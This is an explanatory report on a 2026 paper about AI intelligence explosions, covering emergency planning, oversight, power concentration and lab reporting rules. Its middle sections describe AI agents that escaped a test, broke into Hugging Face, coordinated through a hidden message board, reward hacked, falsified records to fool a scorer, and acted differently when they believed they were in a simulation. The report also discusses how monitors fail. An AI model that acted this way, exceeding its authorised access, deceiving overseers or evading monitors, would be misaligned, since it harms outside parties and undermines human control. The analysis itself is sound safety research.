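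Here the defenders already have a replacement, so AI doesn't need to invent one. The slow part is installing it in every service and device that uses the old methods, some of which can't easily be updated. Anyone who has recorded encrypted messages can also keep them and try to read them later, and new encryption can't protect those copies. However, the companies and the government warned publicly while there was still something to protect, as a good early-warning system should.

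### Emergency plans

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments write emergency response plans in advance and put them into effect as evidence of an explosion emerges. Their paper mentions plans for geopolitical instability, loss of control and severe effects on jobs, and their GovAI summary adds major cyber and biological incidents.

The paper doesn't describe the plans in detail. A useful plan would need at least a signal to start it, someone with the authority to act, and resources ready to use. The table gives one possible outline, drawing on several of the paper's other proposals, such as war games, incident sharing and funding for medical countermeasures. Plans for loss of control would depend on what people can still see and switch off.

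| Emergency | Signal that starts the plan | First actions | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | A new model finds serious flaws in widely used software | Key defenders get early access and share what they find | A list of defenders, legal permission to share, staff to install fixes |
| Biological | A model gives major help with dangerous pathogens, or an unexplained outbreak begins | The lab restricts the model, and health agencies expand testing and prepare vaccines | Stockpiles, spare factory capacity, research on countermeasures |
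| Labour market | Job losses rise sharply in work that AI can do | Temporary income support begins | A law that authorises payments and a system that can make them |
| Geopolitical | A country seems to be rapidly scaling up automated research, or a rival threatens to act against it | Leaders exchange information through a direct channel | The channel itself, practice in war games, clear positions on deterrence |

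The last column is the most important because it contains the work that takes longest, such as training a security team or building a vaccine factory. By contrast, a government can activate a plan in a day.

Many governments have general plans for pandemics and large cyberattacks that they could adapt, but plans for very fast AI progress are a newer idea. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that RAND, a US research organisation, recommended in September that the United States build "break-glass plans" for crises. These plans are part of what RAND calls a "Freedom of Action" strategy, under which the country should spend money now to keep its options open because nobody knows which policy will work best. The recommendation suggests that RAND found the country's existing plans inadequate.

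The response to Mythos also looks improvised, at least from the outside. The White House dealt with the danger with a request to one company. In July, Hersman called for an AI threat fusion centre, an office where different organisations would pool information about threats. The joint appeal in December suggests that the government and the big technology companies can coordinate on encryption, but security experts had prepared for that problem. An unfamiliar biological threat or a sudden loss of jobs would involve different agencies and much less agreement about what to do.

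Plans go out of date, and one that a government reviews once a year would need a review every five weeks if progress were ten times as fast as today. Plans also cover only dangers that someone has thought of, and Mowshowitz warns that AI will gain abilities in ways people did not consider in advance. That is a good argument for general preparation alongside specific plans. Chan and colleagues propose, among other things, that governments find safe ways to use AI in their own policy work, so that they can respond faster to whatever happens. This would help most with analysis and drafting, and much less with votes, negotiations or court cases.

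### Benefits and defences would come sooner too

Chan and colleagues say faster progress would also bring forward benefits such as medical treatments and atom-by-atom manufacturing, by years or even decades. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect that AI able to do human research work would probably compress decades of progress into years or months. They think this could bring much longer healthy lives, material abundance for everyone and better tools for cooperation and government. These benefits are a reason for caution about deliberately slowing AI research, since people who are ill now would have to wait longer for new treatments.

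Defences could also arrive early. AI might speed up safety research, and Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which it helped people find common ground in political discussions. Society would also have more time if AI became superhuman in only a few fields at first. The physical limits that slow vaccines also slow many dangerous technologies, because a new weapon needs experiments, materials and factories too. Software and self-replicating viruses need little of these, which is partly why they are dangerous.

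MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless argue that people cannot leave every problem to future AI, because some challenges will arise before AI can help with them and some opportunities to act will close early.

Whether a faster pace helps or hurts depends on whether the danger or the defence would come first at today's pace. Suppose a danger is ten years of research away, and the defence needs five years of research and two years of production. At today's pace, the defence is ready three years before the danger arrives. If all research becomes ten times faster but production doesn't, the danger arrives after one year and the defence after two and a half, leaving society exposed for 18 months.

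Suppose instead that the danger is five years away, and the defence needs seven years of research and one year of production. At today's pace, the defence comes three years late. With research ten times faster, it comes about 14 months late. Acceleration shortens the period of exposure in this case, but the exposure begins four and a half years sooner. In both examples, most of the remaining delay comes from production. Before they know which vaccine they will need, governments could reduce this delay by building factories that can make many different ones.

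## Losing human oversight of AI research

Faster research would bring some dangers sooner, including loss of control over AI systems. Chan and colleagues argue that automation would also make loss of control more likely, because the people who now find and fix faults in AI systems would do less and less of the work in which those faults appear.

### How people could lose control

Researchers find many faults by accident. Someone who runs an experiment by hand may notice that a score looks too good, open the files and discover that the model had access to the answers. If agents write the code, run the experiment and summarise the result, nobody has a reason to open the files.

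Chan and colleagues write that people could lose the opportunities and the expertise to find and fix problems. A lab can restore the opportunities fairly quickly by ordering a review. Expertise takes longer to rebuild, since staff who have spent years approving agents' work may have forgotten how to debug a training run, and new staff may never have learned. OpenAI has not yet reached that point, because its researchers still often have to step in on longer tasks.

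Faults could also pass from one generation of models to the next. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, could "poison" the development of their successors. A system might do this deliberately, by altering training data to preserve its own aims, or unintentionally. For example, if a model that tends to accept plausible but wrong answers grades the next model's work, the next model will learn to give such answers.

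Such faults pile up when staff fix fewer of them. Suppose each new model adds ten hidden faults, and staff fix a certain share of all the hidden faults before building the next one. If they fix 80%, the number of hidden faults levels off at about 12. If they fix 20%, it levels off at 50, and if they fix none, it keeps rising. The real problem could be worse, because a fault that makes a model misreport its work also makes its other faults harder to find.

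More capable systems may be harder to correct even when people know something is wrong. Chan and colleagues write that recent generations have become harder to oversee, citing OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra. They also suggest that future systems could keep running outside their operators' computers, in persistent networks that act against human interests. If a lab then retrained or switched off its own copy, the others would be unaffected. Anthropic also writes that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of people losing control.

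### Marginalisation or extinction

Chan and colleagues write that loss of control could lead to a range of catastrophes, "including, at the extreme, the marginalization or extinction of humanity". They don't define marginalization, but in their GovAI summary they describe superintelligent systems that "irreversibly escape human control and act to marginalize humanity". The natural reading is that people would survive but no longer have much influence over their future. They might still hold elections, for example, while AI systems controlled everything a government could decide.

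The paper doesn't describe how either outcome would come about, but refers readers to the International AI Safety Report 2026 and a 2024 article in *Science*, which share several of its authors. It says only that the outcome "could potentially" follow, places it at the far end of a range, and gives no probability. The press article *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026) quotes the warning about extinction but leaves out marginalisation.

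Weak oversight alone would make AI systems unreliable, which is a serious but ordinary problem, and would not lead to either outcome. For people to lose control permanently, the systems would also need goals that conflict with human interests and enough ability to resist correction. Chan and colleagues argue that automation makes such goals harder to detect, and that an intelligence explosion would quickly give the systems that ability.

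### The Hugging Face incident

Their main example comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to training runs in May and June. OpenAI had meant many of the agents in those runs to work alone and without internet access. From 12 May, some of them left notes on a shared internal service, which became an improvised message board, and some found ways to reach the internet. One OpenAI team saw instances of both in late May. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who dealt with it did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. They repaired the service, unintentionally wiping the board, and restarted the tests.

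In ExploitGym, one of these tests, a model must break into practice software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may have no solution. By 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks had rebuilt the board. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face, then gained full administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI discovered the activity after a security alert on 19 July. By then, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and announced it publicly.

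In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), investigating on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents on the rebuilt board and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, although the September paper reads as if all 1,200 did. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. But once the attack was under way, over 90% of the agents active on the board quickly joined.

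The known harm was limited. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They obtained some private data and login details for the company's messaging platform, and copied private test data into a public data set. They also got into a customer's application at another cloud company, Modal. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products or its customers' data.

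#### Why the agents did it

OpenAI puts much of the blame on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. Most of the agents had already worked out the right code for their task by cheating. They then read that the test also checked how a model had found the code, and kept attacking Hugging Face to find a way around that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

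The agents' written reasoning shows that some recognised the problem. One noted that the task did not cover attacks on an outside company, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had then reinforced it. This gives some support to the idea that faults can build up unnoticed during development. But it happened within the training of one model and is not evidence that an AI system deliberately corrupted its successor.

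The evidence most clearly supports the claim that people miss things. OpenAI has large security and safety teams, yet 68 days passed between the first note on the board and the alert that led the company to discover the full extent of what had happened. If AI progress were ten times as fast as today, those 68 days would contain nearly two years of progress at today's pace.

#### How OpenAI responded

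OpenAI locked away the main model involved, which it had never planned to release. It paused some training of models meant for release, kept its largest planned run on hold, and moved staff to security and alignment. It now requires automated monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

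These expensive measures did not end the problem. Gioino reports that in late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

### Models without their public safeguards

Alan Chan and Sam Manning of GovAI held a briefing in Washington on 29 September. Their paper is about a future risk, but they spent most of the briefing on problems they said already existed. Chan said that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" at the labs. He said missing cyber safeguards and too little red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) were "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents", but did not say which ones.

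Chan also said the tests that labs publish before releasing a model may not reflect how they have used it themselves. A test of one agent on a short task, with the public safeguards on, gives little idea of what hundreds of agents will do over several days without those safeguards. Chan concluded that outsiders can't completely trust what labs say about the safety of their models, which is part of the case for auditors.

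Both labs confirm that they ran the tests without their usual safeguards. In its first statement on the incident, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that it had "intentionally not enabled" them because it wanted to test the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the same reason for the tests in which Claude broke into three organisations. Anthropic says such tests are safe only if the test environment is properly contained, and that its public safeguards would have blocked what Claude did.

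When testing how well a model can hack, there is good reason to switch off a filter that refuses hacking requests, since otherwise the test would measure the filter instead of the model. But this doesn't justify switching off monitoring, because a monitor that only reads the model's reasoning and alerts staff doesn't change how well the model can hack. OpenAI says the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

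However, both statements are about tests of hacking ability, while Chan's claim covers internal use more generally. OpenAI says that before the incident it already monitored a significant majority of its staff's use of coding agents and many of its largest training runs. So the evidence that labs switch safeguards off is strong for hacking tests but much weaker for everyday research, which an intelligence explosion would depend on. Outsiders can't easily check whether safeguards are on in either case. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards should cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view as well as public releases.

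### AI that monitors AI

Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the paper's authors, told the Wall Street Journal that AI is now needed to monitor the work of AI agents, because human abilities alone are not enough. (정, who reports the remark, identifies Song as a vice-president at Meta.)

In the Hugging Face incident, a group of 1,200 agents produced 70,000 messages and files in about five days. A person reading one a minute for eight hours a day would need 146 working days to get through them, not counting the agents' reasoning. The September paper's central estimate is that a fully automated lab would have 20 million AI researchers.

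But people then have to trust the monitor. Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem, and Chan told reporters that the AI tools investigators used on the agents' records were "super, super unreliable". Wijk and colleagues report that their classifier was especially bad at distinguishing direct attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs.

OpenAI is more positive, reporting that its monitors were very effective when it ran them on the incident afterwards. Both assessments can be right, because noticing that an agent is attacking another company is much easier than working out what hundreds of agents were trying to do. OpenAI had also tuned its monitor using what it learned from the investigation, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the monitor would catch unfamiliar misbehaviour.

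False alarms are another difficulty. If a monitor watched 20 million AI researchers and wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 each day, staff would have 20,000 alerts to check daily. At half an hour each, that would be full-time work for 1,250 people. The lab could use a second AI system to sort the alerts, but someone would have to check that system too.

A monitor may also share the faults of the system it watches, particularly if the same lab trained both on similar data. It needs an accurate record to work from. Manning said at the briefing that the agents had tried to "cover their tracks" and modify their reasoning transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents did try to falsify the record of their actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small successful falsifications. But in the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated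 scorer, not people, and showed no interest in altering the record of their reasoning.

That is reassuring about the agents' motives, but a false entry in the records misleads a human investigator just as well as it misleads a scorer. Today's monitors work largely because models write down what they are about to do. If a future model kept its plans out of its written reasoning, OpenAI's main method of detection would be much less useful.

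An AI monitor can still spot an obvious violation even when it is weaker than the system it watches, and a lab can combine several monitors with limits on what agents can access. It is harder to tell whether a weak supervisor can judge work it doesn't understand, and Anthropic's April experiment with Claude agents did not settle this for full-size models.

### From today's agents to superintelligence

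Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get. This was a personal view, but OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot".

The best argument for taking the incident that seriously is that it required so little. The agents had a narrow goal and were very persistent, and their overseers did not connect the early signs. Nobody told the agents to cooperate, and they did not need superhuman intelligence or any hostility to people. Automated research would involve far more agents, with fewer people watching each one. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

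*AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm. The total is hard to interpret without knowing how many times the models ran.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which it broke into real systems, or about one in 23,500. At that rough rate, 20 million AI researchers doing one run a day would cause about 850 break-ins daily. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT models can cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, which would still leave about eight a day. These figures far overstate how often break-ins would happen in ordinary research,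 because Anthropic had told Claude to hack something, but a failure that is rare today could still become routine at the scale of an automated lab.

The conditions, however, were unusual. OpenAI and Anthropic had both asked their models to break into computers, with safeguards off, and OpenAI's agents had tasks that may have been impossible. Anthropic considers its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. It had told Claude there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Kok Tin Gan, who runs the cybersecurity company NyxLab, says in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that nobody should be surprised when an AI with an open-ended goal goes outside its intended scope. On this view, the remedy is ordinary security work, such as limiting what agents may do and requiring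 approval for risky actions.

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects that the word "rogue" unhelpfully treats software as a person. That is a fair criticism of the headlines, since OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test and there is no sign that they were pursuing freedom or power for its own sake. They also interfered with each other, and their attack on Hugging Face faded as OpenAI's test runs ended. The persistent networks described in the paper, by contrast, would have to survive without the lab's computers.

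The agents' narrow goal is only partly reassuring. To pass a test, they sought passwords, administrator rights and help from other agents, which are useful for almost any goal. A much more capable system with an equally narrow goal could do far more damage in the same way. But a superintelligent system might also understand much better what its developers wanted. Whether it would act on that understanding depends on its training, and these incidents provide little evidence about that.

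Some evidence suggests that training can help. Of the three Claude models in Anthropic's incidents, the oldest continued its attack after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic later tested two newer models in a simulated copy of one incident. They took harmful actions substantially less often than the original model had, but still at "concerning rates". They did so only after stating that their environment was simulated.

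That last detail makes the result hard to interpret. The models correctly concluded that they were in a simulation, so they might have behaved well on a real network. But the original model had also concluded that it was in a simulation, and the harmful software it published ran on 15 real computers. If models behave differently depending on whether they think a situation is real, tests become less informative, and a lab might not learn how a more powerful system behaves until it has given that system real access.

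## Shifts of power between states, companies and branches of government

Chan and colleagues describe a third danger, which could arise even if AI systems did exactly what their operators wanted. They argue that states, companies and branches of government can restrain each other only while none of them can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others". An intelligence explosion could turn one party's small lead into that ability.

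### How a small lead grows

Suppose one lab is seven months ahead of another and both advance at today's pace. The leader's AI systems then take over its research and make it ten times faster. The follower reaches the same point seven months later, and in that time the leader has made progress that would take 70 months at today's pace. The gap has grown from seven months of progress to almost six years. If the follower's research then becomes ten times faster too, the gap stops growing but doesn't shrink.

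The table shows the gap at the moment the follower automates its research, in progress at today's pace.

| Initial lead | Leader twice as fast | Leader ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months | 10 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 3 years 4 months |
| 7 months | 14 months | 5 years 10 months |
| 14 months | 2 years 4 months | 11 years 8 months |

A follower that never automates, perhaps because it has too few chips, falls another nine months behind every month. If both sides automate on the same day, however, a seven-month lead shrinks to about three weeks, because the follower makes the same progress ten times faster.

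A large lead in AI is decisive only if rivals can no longer resist the leader. Whether anyone could gain such an advantage is one of the five main uncertainties in the RAND strategy paper that Clark summarises. Chan and colleagues give the example of cyberspace, where attacks need little manufacturing. Physical weapons would take longer to build, and a nuclear-armed state could retaliate unless the leader could disable its arsenal. The paper also notes that checks on power could survive if the technology spreads, and that advances in fields that favour defence could make the world more stable.

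### The United States and China

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14, in data through December 2025. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

The US and China look almost level on other measures. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites a 2.7% gap from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3%. These figures can be compatible with an eight-month lag, because once the best models answer most test questions correctly, their scores bunch together and a few points can represent months of work. None of these measures covers the models that labs keep for their own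 use, which would drive an intelligence explosion.

Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). It was weaker still at hacking, the field where a decisive lead seems most plausible. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models.

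The gap in compute is much wider. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the biggest US cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. That share, which excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, has been falling. Domestic production is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of the fast memory that AI chips need, its 2028 output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

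In a software intelligence explosion, the number of chips each side has would probably matter more than today's model rankings, because it determines how many AI researchers each side can run. But a country with fewer chips could still take part. One large Huawei site holds the equivalent of about 81,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is a sixth of what OpenAI was using to run models when Epoch AI estimated its workforce, so on the September paper's assumptions the site could support more than 3 million AI researchers.

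US policy could change the balance too. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. But a US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced US chips in overseas data centres. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

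### How a lead leaks

Developers that trail a leader can copy its work through distillation rather than repeat it, by training their own models on a stronger model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story based on more than 300 Chinese documents, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used this method to improve a model from Alibaba. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages.

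A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason China has caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying better engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. US labs have become better at blocking distillation, which partly explains why the Chinese company Z.AI is late with its next flagship model.

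Published research and open models also spread methods. But both publication and distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, depend on the leading lab's choices. A lab that used its newest model only for its own research would give competitors no answers to copy, so they could lose these ways of catching up when its lead was growing fastest.

A rival that stole the leader's model three months into the seven-month example would close a gap of 34 months at once. If it had only a twentieth of the leader's chips, it could run only a twentieth as many copies and would start to fall behind again. Chan and colleagues suggest running some automated research on isolated networks, partly to prevent such theft.

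### Why a rival might act first

A state that expects to be defenceless in a year has a reason to act while it still can, even if the leading state has made no threats. In the same example, a government that took four months to notice the speed-up and agree on a response would be 43 months behind. It would therefore have to decide early, when the evidence was weakest. Most of that evidence is inside the labs, so a rival could also mistake an ordinary expansion for the start of an intelligence explosion.

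*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how this danger might lead to mutual restraint, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In this account, each major power knows that the others could sabotage a destabilising AI project, for example with a cyberattack, so none has much reason to start one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are advocating attacks, and say that states already have the means and the motive to threaten sabotage.

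*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence a promising alternative to a race, because it would slow both sides, but lists serious problems with it. Threats of sabotage could escalate into war. Sabotage would probably only delay AI progress. And if labs became very hard to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. This last problem puts the September paper's own measures in conflict, because isolated networks that protect a model from theft also protect the project from cyberattack.

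Chan and colleagues ask governments to consider clarifying "whether and how" they would deter others from scaling up automated AI research, possibly together with other countries. They don't propose a particular threat. To make its position clear, a government would have to state what activity it would respond to, how it would recognise that activity, what it would do in response and how the other side could avoid that response. The activity is hard to define because automation increases gradually and out of sight, whereas a missile launch is a single visible event. A government could also rule out using force, and saying so might calm a nervous rival.

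A state's threat against foreign AI programmes is more credible as a safety measure if the state accepts the same limit itself. In RAND's version of deterrence, the United States halts its own frontier development above set thresholds and, if necessary, destroys foreign programmes. RAND treats leading in AI while suppressing everyone else as a separate strategy, dominance. Clark thinks current US policy fits neither strategy and mostly amounts to acceleration.

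### One company over its rivals and its government

Forethought argues that a software explosion could concentrate power in one company if it were large enough for the front-runner to pull very far ahead. A short head start might be enough, since a tenfold speed-up turns a one-month lead into a ten-month lead.

The company's main advantage over a government would be secret access to advanced AI. Chan and colleagues warn that people with such access could threaten institutions, for instance by using AI to persuade key decision-makers. A lab could prepare its lobbying and legal strategy with a model officials didn't know existed, while the officials used the latest public version.

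For now, governments and other companies have strong ways to restrain a lab. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its from Google and Amazon. Either lab would be in trouble if its suppliers cut it off, whether by choice or on a government's orders. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The threat of losing compute is a much weaker check on Google, which owns both a frontier lab and its chips. It may weaken for the other labs too, because Epoch AI thinks the top labs could capture a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years.

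A government could also side with one company against the rest. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let a government slow research everywhere except at a favoured lab. That lab would then face little restraint from competitors or regulators.

### A president over Congress and the courts

The third case requires much less AI progress than the other two. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in his 2025 lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that AI could greatly increase a president's control over the executive branch. He told Executive Functions that he meant the AI of the next three to five years, not superintelligence.

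*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) explains how this could happen in the United States. Winter also co-wrote the September paper. Presidents now depend on officials who may refuse an unlawful order, resign or talk to the press. Leaks exposed the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib. AI agents would by default obey their superiors and keep secrets.

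Suppose an unlawful plan needs 100 officials, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is 0.6%. If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only five officials, the chance rises to 77%. Chan and colleagues likewise write that automating key state functions could reduce the human support needed to seize or consolidate power.

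AI could also act before a court can issue an injunction, and an AI agent on the internet can hide which government agency it works for. Congress and the courts could use AI too, but Congress has hundreds of members who disagree, while the executive has one head and many more tasks to automate.

The change may be slower and less one-sided. Governments are slow to adopt software. Officials' resistance also blocks lawful policies that voters chose, and some of the three authors want AI to have a large role in government. But the danger doesn't depend on any particular value of *r*, so doubts about an intelligence explosion don't justify postponing safeguards.

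### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Among other safeguards, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require their AI systems to follow the law. The idea comes from *Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Winter and two colleagues. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates its core claim that designers should build AI agents to reject illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people the agents work for. The proposal is modelled on the law of agency, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf. An employee has to obey the law whatever the employer says, so employers can't escape it by delegating.

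Punishment may not work as well on AI as on people. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that developers may not want to design agents that respond to sanctions, that people may be unable to disable an agent more capable than they are, and that an agent's motives may be very unlike a person's. An agent that treated the law as binding in itself would obey it without the threat of punishment.

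Existing US policy partly addresses this problem. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, quoted in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), requires national-security AI to be "steerable, and controllable" and to operate "in accordance with applicable laws, government policies, and guidance". But the executive writes the policies and guidance, and an official could read "controllable" to mean that the system must yield when someone insists.

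The hardest problem is who decides what the law means. If the system accepts the interpretation of the president's lawyers, a biased legal opinion could authorise almost anything. If it relies on its own interpretation, software could overrule elected officials on questions that judges dispute. A workable compromise might be for the system to refuse only clear violations and send doubtful cases to a person outside the chain of command, though this would be slow in an emergency.

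Outsiders would also need to know that the refusal works. O'Keefe and colleagues ask how Congress could be confident that a system has no hidden backdoor, and whether an enemy could exploit legal limits built into military AI. The Hugging Face incident gives reason to doubt that refusals are reliable, because one agent paused only until another told it to go ahead. Even a system that always obeyed the law would offer little protection against a government that changed the law first or a company that gained its power legally.

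### Tools for detecting and contesting misuse

Chan and colleagues suggest other safeguards that would help people outside the executive keep up with it: buying AI tools that strengthen the checks between branches of government, publishing key information about government AI systems, and giving citizens and civil society timely access to AI that can detect, document and contest unlawful uses. A campaign group might use such a system to find a pattern in thousands of benefit refusals and draft a legal challenge.

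O'Keefe and colleagues raise more specific possibilities as research questions. Government AI could send automatic updates to congressional committees, report suspected abuses or comply automatically with subpoenas. Auditing software might inspect it without revealing secrets, and whistleblowers could get an untraceable way to contact inspectors general. *Law at the Speed of AI* also considers agents that hide who runs them. It argues that people can trace responsibility through a chain of agents only if each one is registered from its creation. An organisation could then turn away unregistered agents, but a secret government programme could still hack into its systems.

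The government could have better AI than the public, and more of it. Epoch AI puts the average lag for open models in 2026 at four months. If the public's tools stayed four months behind the government's while AI advanced ten times as fast as it does today, they would be behind by 40 months of progress at today's pace. Giving everyone the newest model would close that gap, but people who want to attack hospitals or make pathogens would get the model too. Vetted access for courts, watchdogs and selected civil-society groups would reduce the danger, provided the executive didn't do the vetting.

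Better tools also won't make institutions act. A Congress that supports the president for partisan reasons may ignore even excellent evidence of abuse, and a flood of AI-written lawsuits could slow the courts down. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore ask whether government AI could obey court orders automatically, including an order to stop. The executive would have little reason to add this feature voluntarily, but Congress could try to make it a condition of funding the system.

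## Reporting rules and auditors inside the labs

Congress, a court or a regulator can restrain a lab only if it knows what the lab is doing, and labs use their newest models internally before outsiders see them. The September paper's first policy demand is therefore for information. Chan and colleagues ask policymakers to consider:

- requiring labs to send standardised reports on their automated research to governments and outside auditors
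- paying for outside organisations that can measure automation themselves
- requiring independent bodies to test AI systems before a lab uses them internally, or to place their own staff inside some labs.

They think the strictest rules make the most sense for labs whose systems are the best at AI research or exceed a set level of ability in it.

### What labs would report

The reports should help officials judge how likely an explosion is, notice when one starts and see whether people still oversee the research. The paper lists the reports' topics only briefly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) is much more detailed, proposing 14 metrics and explaining how each could mislead.

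#### How much of the research AI does

A lab could report the share of tasks that AI completes with little supervision, as Anthropic already does. It could also report how much time researchers spend checking AI's work and how much compute goes to running agents internally. These figures would show how close the lab is to doing research without people.

But the share of tasks done by AI can obscure the most important change. Suppose AI does 99 of a lab's 100 research tasks and a person does the last one, choosing what to study. Progress may be slow because everything waits for that person. When AI takes over the last task, the reported share rises by only one percentage point, but research could suddenly become much faster.

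Labs also have reasons to overstate the figure, because a high number impresses investors, or to understate it, because a low one might keep regulators away. They could do either by changing how they define "task" or "supervision".

#### How fast AI is improving

One measure of progress is how much less compute a lab needs each year to reach a fixed score on a test. A large and lasting increase in these yearly savings would be one of the most direct signs of an explosion.

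The measure misses improvements in the best models' scores. The cost of scoring 50% on a test could keep falling while the best model stays at 75%. The gains might also come from larger training runs, because some methods work better at scale. A model that has seen the test questions in training will score too high. A lab that reported only on its released models would leave out its latest progress.

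#### How the lab divides its research spending

Chan and colleagues want to know how labs divide this money between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. The split would help economists estimate *r*. Ho and Whitfill had to estimate it from the number of people who had published papers in each field and from rough figures for OpenAI. The split would also help show whether a shortage of compute limits research.

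A simpler version is compute as a percentage of all research spending. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on staff and $4 billion on compute, so the share is 80%. If the price of compute halves and nothing else changes, the share falls to 67%, even though AI does as much of the work as before. One very large training run would raise the share. Labs also have some freedom in how they classify compute, since the same chips can run experiments in the morning and agents in the afternoon.

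#### AI's part in important decisions

Labs would report how they use AI when deciding whether to launch a training run, how to share compute between teams or whether to release a model. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest a short survey each time staff approve such a decision. It would ask whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes.

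The answers would show whether people still choose the direction of research. But staff may not want to admit how much they relied on AI, and a manager who approves an AI's plan after two minutes can truthfully report that a person made the decision.

#### How people oversee the AI systems

A permission list sets out what agents may do without approval, such as changing important code or starting a training run. Labs can produce one with little extra work because they have to set these permissions anyway. But in practice, staff may grant exceptions easily or approve requests without reading them.

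Red-teaming is a better test. The lab instructs an AI system to sabotage research in a closed copy of its working environment, then reports how many attempts its monitors catch. This measures how well the monitors detect sabotage, but not how often AI systems would attempt it on their own. A lab could also raise its score by choosing attacks that are easy to catch. Checking a random sample of finished work would add evidence about ordinary mistakes, including how long each one went unnoticed.

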